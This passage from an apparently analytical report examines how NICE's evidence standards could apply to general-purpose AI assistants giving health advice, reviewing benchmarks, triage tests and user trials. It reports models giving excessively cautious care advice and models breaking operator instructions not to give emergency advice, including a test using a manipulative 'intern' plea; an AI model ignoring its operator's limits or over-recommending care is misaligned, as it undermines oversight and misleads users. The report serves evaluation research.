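Nwe and colleagues measured the two specialists' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32, which they call poor. Only six of the 34 disagreements happened because someone overlooked a feature. The rest came from unclear tiers, unclear app descriptions, and apps that fitted several tiers or none.

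Thirteen of the disagreements were between tiers 3a and 3b, which NICE has since combined into tier C. Without them, the specialists would have disagreed on 28% of the apps instead of 45%. However, the groups within tier C still have different evidence requirements, so combining the tiers did not remove the practical problem. The specialists also worked from descriptions and screenshots without downloading the apps, which probably made agreement harder.

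The specialists agreed much better on whether an app's context made it riskier, for example because its users were vulnerable (kappa 0.79). This is encouraging because two assessors might quickly agree that the ambulance question is dangerous even if they disagreed on its group. But the result covers only part of the risk assessment, because the specialists could not answer three of the five context questions from the descriptions.

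Respondents to NICE's survey for the 2022 update were broadly positive about the ESF, and most thought its purpose was clear. That is compatible with the poor agreement between assessors, since people can like a classification and still apply it differently. Assessors would probably disagree more about an assistant than they did about apps, because the apps at least came with descriptions of their health functions.

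### Model, product, use case or conversation

The carer's requests fall into two tiers and several groups, so an assessor has to decide whether to assign a tier to the language model, the whole product, a particular use or a single conversation.

Testing the model is efficient because the results could apply to every product that runs on it. But each product adds its own instructions, and often web search and a memory of past conversations, all of which can change an answer about a drug such as gliclazide. NICE wants studies of the technology in question, and a clear reason for using any evidence from a similar one. A model also has no interface or users of its own, so testing it alone would not show whether a frightened carer understands the reply. The assessor also has to start again when the company replaces the model.

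If the whole product is assessed, NICE's highest-tier rule would put the entire assistant in tier C, in the "treat" group, because it answers questions about calling an ambulance. Using it to write a letter to the council would then require the same evidence as using it for emergency treatment. Assessing the whole product looks simplest because it has a name and a company behind it.

It is also unclear when the company would have enough evidence. A trial in people with diabetes provides little evidence about asthma, and a company that ran trials for 100 conditions would still have no trial for the next one. People can also have several conditions at once, as the father does, and no company could test every combination.

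The same standard could also be read as requiring almost no evidence. Standard 14 asks for evidence to support a product's claimed benefits, so a company that claims no health benefits for its assistant has nothing to support. The amount of evidence needed for the whole product is therefore either unlimited or close to zero, depending on whether the assessor starts from what people ask the assistant or from what the company claims.

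NICE's rule for platforms is that assessors evaluate each programme separately. This does not readily apply to an assistant, which has no separate programmes. A dedicated health section might count as one, but early testers of ChatGPT's health section had most of their health conversations elsewhere in the product.

The MHRA similarly lets makers of mental health software have its modules regulated separately or together, as long as they have evidence that the combination is safe. For an ordinary app, the functionality test reduces the assessor's work. A fixed sign-in form and a library of videos that the user picks from both have low functionality, so neither is likely to be a device. But the MHRA counts signing in through a generative AI chatbot as high functionality. Everything an assistant does uses AI, so this test would exclude nothing and the assessor would have to rely on purpose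 alone.

A use case fits the ESF much better. "Explaining diabetes medicines to adults who care for a relative" has a population and an obvious comparator, such as a pharmacist or the leaflet in the packet, so a researcher could study it. But someone has to list the uses, and this one carer would add five in a week. An assessor would have to choose the most common or dangerous uses and leave the rest without a tier.

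Users will not stay within the list either. The carer may ask about gliclazide and mention in her next message that her father seems confused. Jialin Liu and Siru Liu, in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026), give an example of how a system could handle a mixed request. A young person submits a sleep log and asks what a score on a clinical questionnaire means. The system gives sleep advice and refers the person to a clinician about the score. This would work only if the system reliably recognised which parts of a request to refer, and refusing to answer part of a request could be dangerous in an emergency.

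Liu and Liu would assign a tier by what a system demonstrably does rather than how it is marketed. They distinguish health models from general-purpose chatbots because health models hold sustained health conversations, use personal health information and could affect real decisions. The carer's assistant is sold as general-purpose, but her use of it meets all three criteria, so it may be easier to distinguish between uses than between products.

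Classifying each conversation would follow the risk most closely, but the assessor would know the tier only after the conversation had ended. A company needs to know the requirements before it collects evidence, and nobody can run a trial on one conversation. A person or another AI system would also have to read very private messages. Even then, one conversation might not fit a single tier, because it could begin with a meal plan and end with a medical emergency.

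Use cases are therefore the best unit for deciding what evidence a company should produce. Conversations are more useful for monitoring, where a reviewer could sample them and look closely at the riskiest messages. Tests of the model can still save work on questions such as bias, provided someone repeats a few of them on the finished product.

### Standards that transfer

If even one use puts the product in tier C, all 21 standards may apply. Standards 1 to 4, 9, 20 and 21 would need little change. They concern how a company designs and describes its product, and the company can answer most of them without knowing which illness or service is involved.

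Standard 4, on inequalities, may be the easiest to use. NICE asks makers of data-driven products to describe what they have done to reduce bias between groups. A company can test for bias by sending the same question many times, changing only the person's ethnicity, age or standard of English, and comparing the answers. Liu and Liu cite a study in which an older model recommended surgery for White patients and more conservative care for Black patients whose cases were otherwise identical. The test does not require a defined patient population because it compares versions of the same question.

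Standard 9, on safeguarding, also transfers, although it is less clear whether an assistant is intended for vulnerable people. The father would probably count as an at-risk adult, since he may need community care because of his age and illness and may be unable to look after himself. But he never uses the phone himself, so in NICE's terms he is a "service user", whose care the product affects, while his daughter is the "end user", who operates it. A company that lets hundreds of millions of people ask about health should expect many of them to be vulnerable or to care for someone who is, and it could already describe how it protects them. That description would also have to cover what the assistant itself says, since NICE's guidance on this standard mainly concerns other people on a platform and how the company moderates them.

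Standard 20 calls for a clear account of a product's outputs, benefits and limitations. NICE suggests a model card, a short document that helps people decide whether and when to use a product in someone's care. A model card suits an assistant well, but a carer will probably not read it at the bedside. A warning within the assistant's answer might reach more people. NICE also expects a plan for training users.

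The other four standards are less interesting but still usable. Standard 1 requires a product to meet the safety and quality rules that apply to it. Data protection law applies to an assistant, but many of the other rules NICE lists are for medical devices or products used in the NHS, so passing this standard would prove fairly little. For standard 2, a company could involve carers in testing and report whether they found the assistant acceptable. Standard 3 asks for a description of expected environmental effects, which a company could give for a typical answer. Standard 21 requires load testing, which should not be difficult for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

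### Standards that need rewriting

Another seven standards (5 to 8, 15, 16 and 19) address real problems with assistants but assume a different kind of product.

Standard 5, which covers the data behind a product, makes sense for software trained on 50,000 eye scans. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with health and is not labelled with correct answers. Even with a complete list of sources, a buyer could not judge whether the assistant answers questions about gliclazide correctly. Buyers would learn more by asking about the data used to test the assistant, including who wrote the test questions, how experts judged the answers and whether any of the questions came from carers.

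Under Standard 7, experts should review a product's health information regularly. An app might have 200 pages that a nurse can check, but an assistant writes a new answer each time, so there is no finished text to approve. Reviewers could instead ask each new version a fixed set of questions several times and check the answers against UK guidance. A yearly review would be too slow if the company replaced the model every few months.

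Standard 6 requires a company to define the level of professional oversight, but informal use has none. That would be reasonable for the letter but hard to call proportionate for the ambulance question. A revised standard would need to cover what the assistant does when no professional is involved, including when it directs someone to emergency care.

Standard 8 covers whether relevant UK professionals helped to develop the product or support its use. Its problem is narrower: each professional can vouch for only some of what a general-purpose assistant does. A diabetes nurse could vouch for the explanation of gliclazide but has no special knowledge of council assessments. Endorsements would have to specify the use, or a company could present a few doctors' support as approval of everything its assistant does.

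Standard 19 requires the company to describe its input data fully, but it cannot do so for an assistant that accepts almost any text or image. How the assistant handles missing information is still one of the most important things to test, because the carer may not think to mention her father's kidney disease. A revised standard could include a test of whether the assistant asks for such a fact when it needs it.

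Standard 15, on real-world evidence, is difficult to apply to informal use, which has no pilot site and no agreed expectation of how people will use the product. Informal use does produce vast records, but these contain what people typed and rarely what happened to them afterwards. NICE's "silent mode" could be adapted so that clinicians review the assistant's answers to real, anonymised questions from carers, without anyone acting on those answers. This would find dangerous advice but not show how people respond to it.

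Standard 16, on monitoring, already covers much of what an assessor would want to know about a changing assistant. Bahadori and colleagues call the ESF too static for AI, but the greater difficulty here is that the company has to agree the monitoring plan with an evaluator, and the assistant on the carer's phone has no evaluator. The rule that new functions can require a new evaluation might cover a connection to medical records, but it would not apply if a better model started giving much more specific medical advice without the company adding a function.

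### Standards that fail

Standards 10 to 14, 17 and 18 do not work for an assistant as a whole. The problem begins with standard 10, which requires a defined population. Without one, the company cannot properly complete any of the later steps, including the budget analysis.

- **Standard 10, purpose and population:** In tier C, NICE expects a particular health condition to define the population in most cases. The assistant is for anyone with an internet connection. A company could write "all UK adults", but this would not tell the assessor whose health to measure.
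- **Standard 11, current care:** The carer's requests involve a council assessment, a pharmacist, a dietitian, the ambulance service and perhaps a carers' group. NICE allows for several pathways and asks the company to describe each, which is possible for five requests but not for everything people might ask.
- **Standard 12, care with the product:** In informal use, each person decides whether the assistant replaces a step in care or adds to it, and King's College London found people doing both.
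- **Standard 13, expected effects:** This compares the results of the previous two standards, so it has no comparator if they are empty.
- **Standard 14, effectiveness:** A study needs a population, a comparator and an outcome. For treatment, the comparator should reflect current NHS care, and it is hard to say what that is for a lonely carer who has not asked the NHS for help.
- **Standard 17, budget impact:** The analysis usually takes the point of view of whoever pays for the product. Here that is the carer, or nobody if she uses a free version.
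- **Standard 18, cost-effectiveness:** If no health organisation buys the assistant, there is no budget for its cost to strain, and a company could say that the standard never applies.

The last two failures could hide costs. If the assistant sends too many people to hospital, the ambulance service pays for the journeys even though it didn't choose the product. If it helps carers write better letters, councils may have to provide more care, which would cost them money but benefit the families. The ESF's budget analysis is for an organisation deciding what to buy, although an economist could estimate these effects for the whole country.

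Evaluating each use case separately would solve much of the problem. If the use case were explaining diabetes medicines to carers, a company could specify which carers would use the assistant, describe how they get advice now and compare the assistant with a pharmacist. Standards 10 to 14 would then work, at least in principle, but Standards 17 and 18 would not, because there would still be no buyer.

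The reduced set of 16 standards for early products has the same problem. It keeps standards 10 to 13 and relies on an NHS partner to help collect evidence, but an assistant in informal use has no such partner.

### The missing buyer

A firm that offers its assistant only to the public falls outside NICE's definition of a company. If it also sells a version to hospitals, it probably counts as a company for that version, but this would not obviously make it one for the version on the carer's phone.

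NICE defines an evaluator more widely, as any person or group who judges a product from the information provided. Commissioners and buyers are only examples. A university or charity could therefore classify an assistant and check it against many of the standards. Outside reviewers have already used the ESF similarly. NICE reports that ORCHA, an organisation that reviews health apps, adapted an earlier version for its own evaluations. Most of the apps that Nwe and colleagues studied had not been specifically commissioned.

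An outside reviewer has little influence over the company. A buyer can ask for training records, refuse to sign a contract or make payment depend on a monitoring plan. A charity can test the assistant's answers and publish a report, but it cannot make the company disclose how often users report harm or give notice before changing the model. Standard 16 requires the company's agreement, which the company has little reason to give without a sale.

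Informal use also has no natural moment for an assessment. NICE designed the ESF to inform purchases, and suggests that buyers evaluate products already in use at contract renewal. The carer made her decision when she opened the app, probably for some other purpose. She has no contract to renew, so nobody will ask her later whether the app still works as well as it did.

### When a care provider buys the assistant

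Suppose a home-care agency also visits the father and buys business accounts of the same assistant for its staff. The agency lets them use it to draft letters, look up general information about medicines and plan meals. If a client has a low reading and is confused, staff must follow the agency's emergency procedure and not ask the assistant. The agency does not offer the assistant to clients for company.

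The model is the same, but most of the gaps become smaller.

| Standard | Informal use | Purchase by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, 9, 20, 21 | Usable with small changes | Usable, with staff training under standard 20 |
| 5: data practices | Needs rewriting | Still needs rewriting |
| 6: oversight | No professional involved | A manager or senior carer can check specified outputs |
| 7: health information | No fixed text to review | Still needs rewriting |
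| 8: professional credibility | Support may not match the use | Relevant professionals can judge the permitted uses |
| 10: purpose and population | Undefined | Named tasks, staff and clients |
| 11–12: care before and after | Different for every request | The agency's own procedures |
| 13–14: effects and effectiveness | No comparator | Current practice is the comparator, but studies may not exist |
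| 15: real-world evidence | No pilot site | The agency can run a pilot |
| 16: monitoring | No evaluator | The contract can include a plan |
| 17–18: budget and cost-effectiveness | No relevant budget | Fees and training costs against time saved |
| 19: input data | Cannot list all inputs | The agency can specify what staff should enter |

The agency can also reduce the evidence it needs by buying the assistant for fewer tasks, because the classification depends only on the groups the agency is considering. If the agency limits meal plans to healthy eating and excludes emergency advice, the highest group would be "inform", and an evaluation in ordinary use might be enough. Planning meals to treat diabetes would need a much stronger study.

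The restriction has to work in practice, because NICE considers how people are likely to use a product as well as what its maker intends. A care worker alone with a confused man may ask the assistant anyway, particularly if it has been helpful before. The agency could block such questions or check a sample of records. If staff regularly ask about emergencies, an assessor should return the product to a higher group.

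Problems remain even if a home-care agency buys the assistant. NICE's definition of a company refers to sales to a healthcare provider, and the agency provides social care, though the wording may just be careless. The more practical problem is that a small agency has little power over a large AI company. It may have to accept standard terms, with no access to the training data and no right to keep an older model that worked well.

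Officially recommending an assistant could also change its legal position. If health professionals regularly recommend a wellbeing app for moderate depression, the MHRA treats this as a sign of a medical purpose, even if the maker describes the app as a wellbeing product. The maker should then either have it regulated as a medical device or stop the medical use. An NHS service that recommended an assistant to lonely carers with low mood might put its maker in the same position. Carers who used the assistant without a recommendation could have the same conversations without anyone reviewing its regulatory status.

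Even a well-organised buyer would need evidence that the assistant helps. NICE notes that the effectiveness of data-driven products depends on the people who use them as well as the algorithm. The agency would therefore need to test the assistant's answers and also find out whether care workers ask the right questions, notice mistakes and make better decisions than before.

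## Experiments with models and with users

Once an assessor has settled on one use of an assistant, such as helping a carer decide whether her father needs an ambulance, the next step is to find evidence that the assistant does this well. Researchers have run many experiments on health questions, but most test the assistant's answers without involving the person who needs them. These tests can support several of NICE's standards on design and health information, but they provide little evidence of effectiveness. In the largest trial to compare chatbots with the sources people normally use for medical advice, the chatbots did not help people make better decisions, although companies have since replaced the models tested.

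### Health benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Few of these conversations have one right answer, so physicians wrote scoring criteria for each, about 48,000 criteria in total. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI's best models at the time outscored physicians. Newer models have since replaced them, but AI scoring against a list of criteria is common in newer tests.

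HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, uses questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, reports that OpenAI selected the 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and an answer's score is its net points divided by the total positive points available. If the positive criteria add up to 10 points, an answer that earns 7 and loses 4 for a mistake scores 0.3. The benchmark's score is the average across all cases, adjusted for answer length, which can influence automated scoring (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

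GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, but 48.1 outside it, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The 11-point difference between two versions of the same model supports NICE's preference for studies of the exact product. The assistant on a carer's phone may perform more like the lower-scoring version.

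None of these scores is a percentage of correct answers. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. OpenAI built the benchmark, and its own product came first. *MDIA* describes such benchmarks as "technical proxies" and warns against treating them as substitutes for clinician-led trials or studies of real outcomes.

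An independent benchmark shows how much results depend on the kind of question. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 1,536 physician-written items. These included multiple-choice questions about guidelines, short cases with a clear question, and real laboratory reports in which the model had to work out what was wrong.

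| Type of item | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Short cases with a clear question | 0.292 | 0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports | 0.182 | 0.447 |

On the laboratory reports, the models were fairly good at finding the relevant information (0.77 on average) but poor at recommending what to do (0.16). The scoring is strict, because an answer with a safety-critical error scores zero and models lose points for failing to name the source of a medical rule, an omission that might not matter to a carer. The materials are also in Chinese. Still, a model that recalls the guidelines almost perfectly may be much worse at applying them to one person, which is what the carer's question about gliclazide, kidney disease and a father who has hardly eaten requires.

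Models also fall short of near-perfect scores on newer patient-focused benchmarks. On *MedPI* (2026), which scores conversations with patients, GPT-5 was one of the strongest models, yet it got between 60% and 70% for core medical competence and for patient safety and care.

Benchmark results also depend on who or what marks the answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 health studies that used AI models as judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and none tested whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time. A judge from the same model family as the tested model may share its gaps in knowledge and overlook the resulting errors.

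In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a panel of the author and two clinicians found 23 of 50 medical answers inappropriate. Four AI judges each accepted between 10 and 16 of those 23 as appropriate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the most lenient. The author's place on the panel weakens the result somewhat, but the gap is large. Zhao and colleagues' automated grader did better, agreeing with the majority of three physicians about as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. It checked many small, specific criteria, which is probably easier than deciding whether a whole answer is appropriate.

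In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The sample was tiny and the laypeople were mostly young, but the result suggests that members of the public may not notice such differences. An assessor should therefore judge acceptability to users (standard 2) separately from accuracy.

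A benchmark could supply the fixed set of questions needed to test assistants against standard 7, on reliable health information, and the paired questions needed to test them for bias under standard 4. It could not show whether a carer acts on an assistant's answer or whether her father benefits.

### Can instructions keep a model within its purpose?

The home-care agency in the earlier example might try to enforce its ban on emergency questions by instructing the assistant to refuse them. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how well such instructions worked on 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3.

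The researchers told each model that it was a support tool in a physician's office and that the FDA had not authorised it as a device. The model was to inform a professional's judgement without replacing it, so it was not to give specific diagnoses or treatments, especially in emergencies. The researchers made three requests in each of five medical fields: one for advice on preventive care, one about an emergency such as a stroke or sepsis, and one from a user claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They made each request five times, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request.

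Both models followed the rules in their final answers on preventive care. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's broke the rules by giving advice that the researchers considered device-like. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance did not change these overall rates. The intern's plea was meant to trick the models into breaking the rules, but GPT-4 broke them less often in response to the plea than when given a description of an emergency.

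A model that obeyed its instructions might sometimes have been more dangerous for the patient. GPT-4 broke them by recommending adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction and naloxone for an opioid overdose, both of which bystanders can give. Weissman and colleagues describe all the models' suggestions as clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for both of these emergencies, although it treats neither.

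Both models are obsolete, so the percentages are not a basis for judging current assistants. The method is still useful. If a company or agency says that an assistant does not diagnose or handle emergencies, an assessor can use the method to test that claim in an afternoon. The result would help the assessor apply standard 10, on intended purpose, and choose a tier. It would not be evidence of effectiveness, because the method measures whether a model follows a rule, not whether anyone is better off.

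### Triage tests

Triage tests are closer to the carer's question about an ambulance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the health section of ChatGPT soon after OpenAI launched it. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of the 60 resulting cases had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as transport.

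ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four options: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently decided which option was right. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to non-urgent cases, usually by suggesting a routine appointment.

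The 51.6% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, which describe two emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in none of its 128 responses. It seems to have recognised emergencies with a classic description but missed some that depend on how an illness is developing.

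In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation also changed more often when family or friends had played down the symptoms (13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% otherwise). Most of the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable. But carers often have to describe someone else's illness, and a carer who believes her father is just tired may play down his symptoms in the same way.

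The most troubling result is that a banner with a crisis line's details appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and less reliably when the person had thought of a method. For one man who had considered taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to whether he is safe.

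### How much the format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) responded to the emergency figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objecting that the test resembled an exam. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where the researchers work, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format.

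On the four emergency vignettes, the models recommended too little care in 17% of responses to the original wording. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and allowed an ordinary written answer, and 21% when they kept the patient-style message but made the models answer with a letter.

The written answers were less alarming than the 50% figure. All of those errors were advice to see someone the same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. Two AI judges had to assign each answer to one of the four options and usually ignored these conditions. A physician reviewed 23 answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and considered 20 of them clinically safe.

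This does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers tested other models, and because each format produced new answers, the models may really have given different advice. In every format, most answers to one asthma vignette still recommended less than emergency care, though the reviewing physician did not think emergency care was the only reasonable choice. In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers had argued that natural conversation restored the models' performance. In their larger test, accuracy was slightly lower with patient-style messages and written answers (78.7%) than with the exam format (81.8%), and they withdrew the general claim.

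The 51.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because it covers only two conditions and depends too much on the scoring. The crisis banner result, however, does not depend on how a judge interprets a written answer, since the banner either appears or it doesn't.

Two other tests from late 2026 each included three assistants. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 answers per assistant on breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* reports 90 per assistant. The table shows how often each assistant recommended less urgent care than the reference answer.

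| Cases | ChatGPT | Gemini | Third assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems, all cases | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% (Grok) |
| Breathing problems, high-risk cases | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% (Grok) |
| Depression in later life | 10.0% | 15.6% | 22.2% (Doubao) |

Results differ considerably between assistants, so a good result for one company's product should not reassure a buyer about another's. In the depression test, when a case called for a crisis response, ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in eight and Doubao in four. The test is particularly relevant to social care because isolated older people are hard to find in the usage data. But it did not involve any older people, so it cannot show what a lonely man of 80 would type or whether he would ring the number he was given.

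Assistants can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots recognised psychiatric emergencies well but tended to recommend more urgent care than necessary in other cases. This is safer for the person asking, but it causes problems if millions of people follow the advice.

A triage test could count towards standard 14, because NICE accepts accuracy studies for the "drive" group. A company would need to test many more kinds of emergency than Ramaswamy and colleagues did, in a format that resembles the real product. It would also have to address NICE's warning that test accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility. A triage test assumes that the user has supplied the right facts and will follow the advice, and studies with people have cast doubt on both assumptions.

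### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne, Adam Mahdi and their colleagues ran the trial, which the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes as the largest user study of its kind. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. The fourth could use any source and mostly searched Google.

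Participants read a detailed medical scenario and imagined it was happening to them at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to gallstones and bleeding around the brain. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as caring for themselves, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

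The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition 94% of the time, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star. People who used the same models did so only about 34% of the time. Bean and colleagues report that the models alone chose the right course of action about 56% of the time, and their users no more than 44% of the time. Chatbot users did no better on either measure than people who relied on their usual sources.

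The two measures point to different problems. The models could identify what was probably wrong, but most of that information was lost in their conversations with users. They were much less reliable at deciding what to do, even when given all the facts. Better communication alone would therefore not have made them good at triage, which is what the carer wants from her assistant when her father is confused.

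About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users left out. One participant wrote about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion when the scenario described gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was terrible, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o's reply was to seek emergency care.

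Users also had trouble choosing between good and bad suggestions in the same answer. Bean argues that users should not have to learn how to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for missing information as doctors do. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026), the digital lead of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues that the public needs teaching as well. Lessons might help someone preparing for an appointment, but a frightened carer may not remember them when she needs them.

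A very accurate model can still be of little use. Suppose a model identifies the right condition 94% of the time when it has all the facts, users supply the essential facts 60% of the time, and they pick out the right suggestion 60% of the time. If these steps are independent, users end up with the right condition in about 34% of cases (0.94 × 0.6 × 0.6). Both 60% figures are invented, and the real steps are probably not independent. In this example, a perfect model would raise the result only to 36%, while a model that got the essential facts from users 90% of the time would raise it to 51%.

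This trial comes closer than any other study of general-purpose assistants to meeting standard 14 for the "drive" group. It was randomised, took place in the UK and had a sensible comparator, since someone deciding at home whether to call a GP would probably search the web or use their own judgement. It also measured decisions as well as answers. But the participants were not ill, so the trial could not measure effects on health, and it did not find the improvement that NICE asks for.

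### Newer models and better interfaces

According to The Star, OpenAI responded that it had phased out the model in the trial and, citing internal data, that newer models were much better at health questions. The company also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care and at asking for relevant context.

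This reply is reasonable, because GPT-4o's results are now dated and people may not do as badly with a newer assistant. But the older models could already name the condition in 94% of cases, so more medical knowledge would not have helped much with that part of the task. For people to do better, newer models would have to be better at asking questions, judging urgency and giving clear advice.

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested how well 22 ChatGPT models judge urgency, using 45 cases from people who had described their symptoms online and wanted to know whether to seek care. Each model assessed every case ten times. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, was wrong in 217 of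 450 responses, and in 216 of those it recommended too much care.

Such mistakes are less dangerous than missed emergencies, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study mainly measured excessive caution. It still matters for an assessment, because if NICE had approved a use based on o1-mini's results, it could not have assumed that later versions would do as well. Many of the models also gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question, so one correct answer might be luck.

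Newer models ask more questions, but not consistently. In the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of the written answers contained a direct question to the patient, with rates of 52% for Gemini 3 Flash and 17% for Claude Opus. The patient could not reply, so the test could not show whether the questions led to better advice. The researchers say that testing this is the most important missing experiment, and they suggest preparing the patient's replies in advance.

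Models may also fail to ask for information they need. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the researchers removed the second half of a user's last message. One shortened message asked for a three-month plan for mild depression after childbirth, and GPT-5.5 produced a complete plan when it should have asked for more information. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, but the carer may omit facts in a similar way, and her message will not look unfinished.

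Even a correct answer can be hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on seeking care, gives the example of someone who writes only that they feel dizzy. The reply from ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 did not make it easy for a layperson to see what to do now. The paper also cites a survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or below-basic health literacy. A long reply that covers every possibility might score well when a physician grades it against a checklist, yet leave one of these adults unsure whether to call an ambulance.

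The best evidence that better interfaces help comes from a randomised study that Google offered to 5,960 American adults through its health app. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of an assistant that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment against a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians judged the structured conversations more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe. People who used the structured versions also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

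So a company can improve these conversations by designing them better. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, and the researchers surveyed people immediately after the conversation. They did not find out whether the appointments went better, or whether a sheet of paper with five questions would have helped just as much. For the ESF, the study is good evidence on acceptability and early evidence on expected effects, but it does not show effectiveness compared with current care.

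No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models. OpenAI may well be right that people would do better now, and it has the users and money to test this. But by the time the results appeared, the company would probably have replaced the version tested, as happened with the Oxford study. Rerunning a benchmark after each update would detect a drop in medical knowledge, but perhaps not a change in how well people understand the answers.

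### Treatment and company

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built to provide therapy, on people in real distress rather than people imagining an illness. They recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

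Among people who used Therabot, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These improvements are impressive and were larger than those on the waiting list, but a waiting list is an easy comparator because people on it know they are not being treated and may put off other ways of getting better. Comparing Therabot with NHS Talking Therapies would be a harder test and closer to what NICE asks for, though the trial's comparison may be realistic for somebody who faces months of waiting.

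Therabot's result shows that a generative chatbot can help some people with mental illness, but not that ChatGPT or Gemini can. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy conversations they had written for the purpose, decided who should use it and monitored the exchanges for safety. A general-purpose assistant may be better at conversation, but anyone can use it and no therapist monitors the conversations. If the carer's loneliness became depression, her assistant's maker could not use this trial to meet standard 14 without explaining why evidence from such a different product should apply.

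*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, is closer to her evening talks. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

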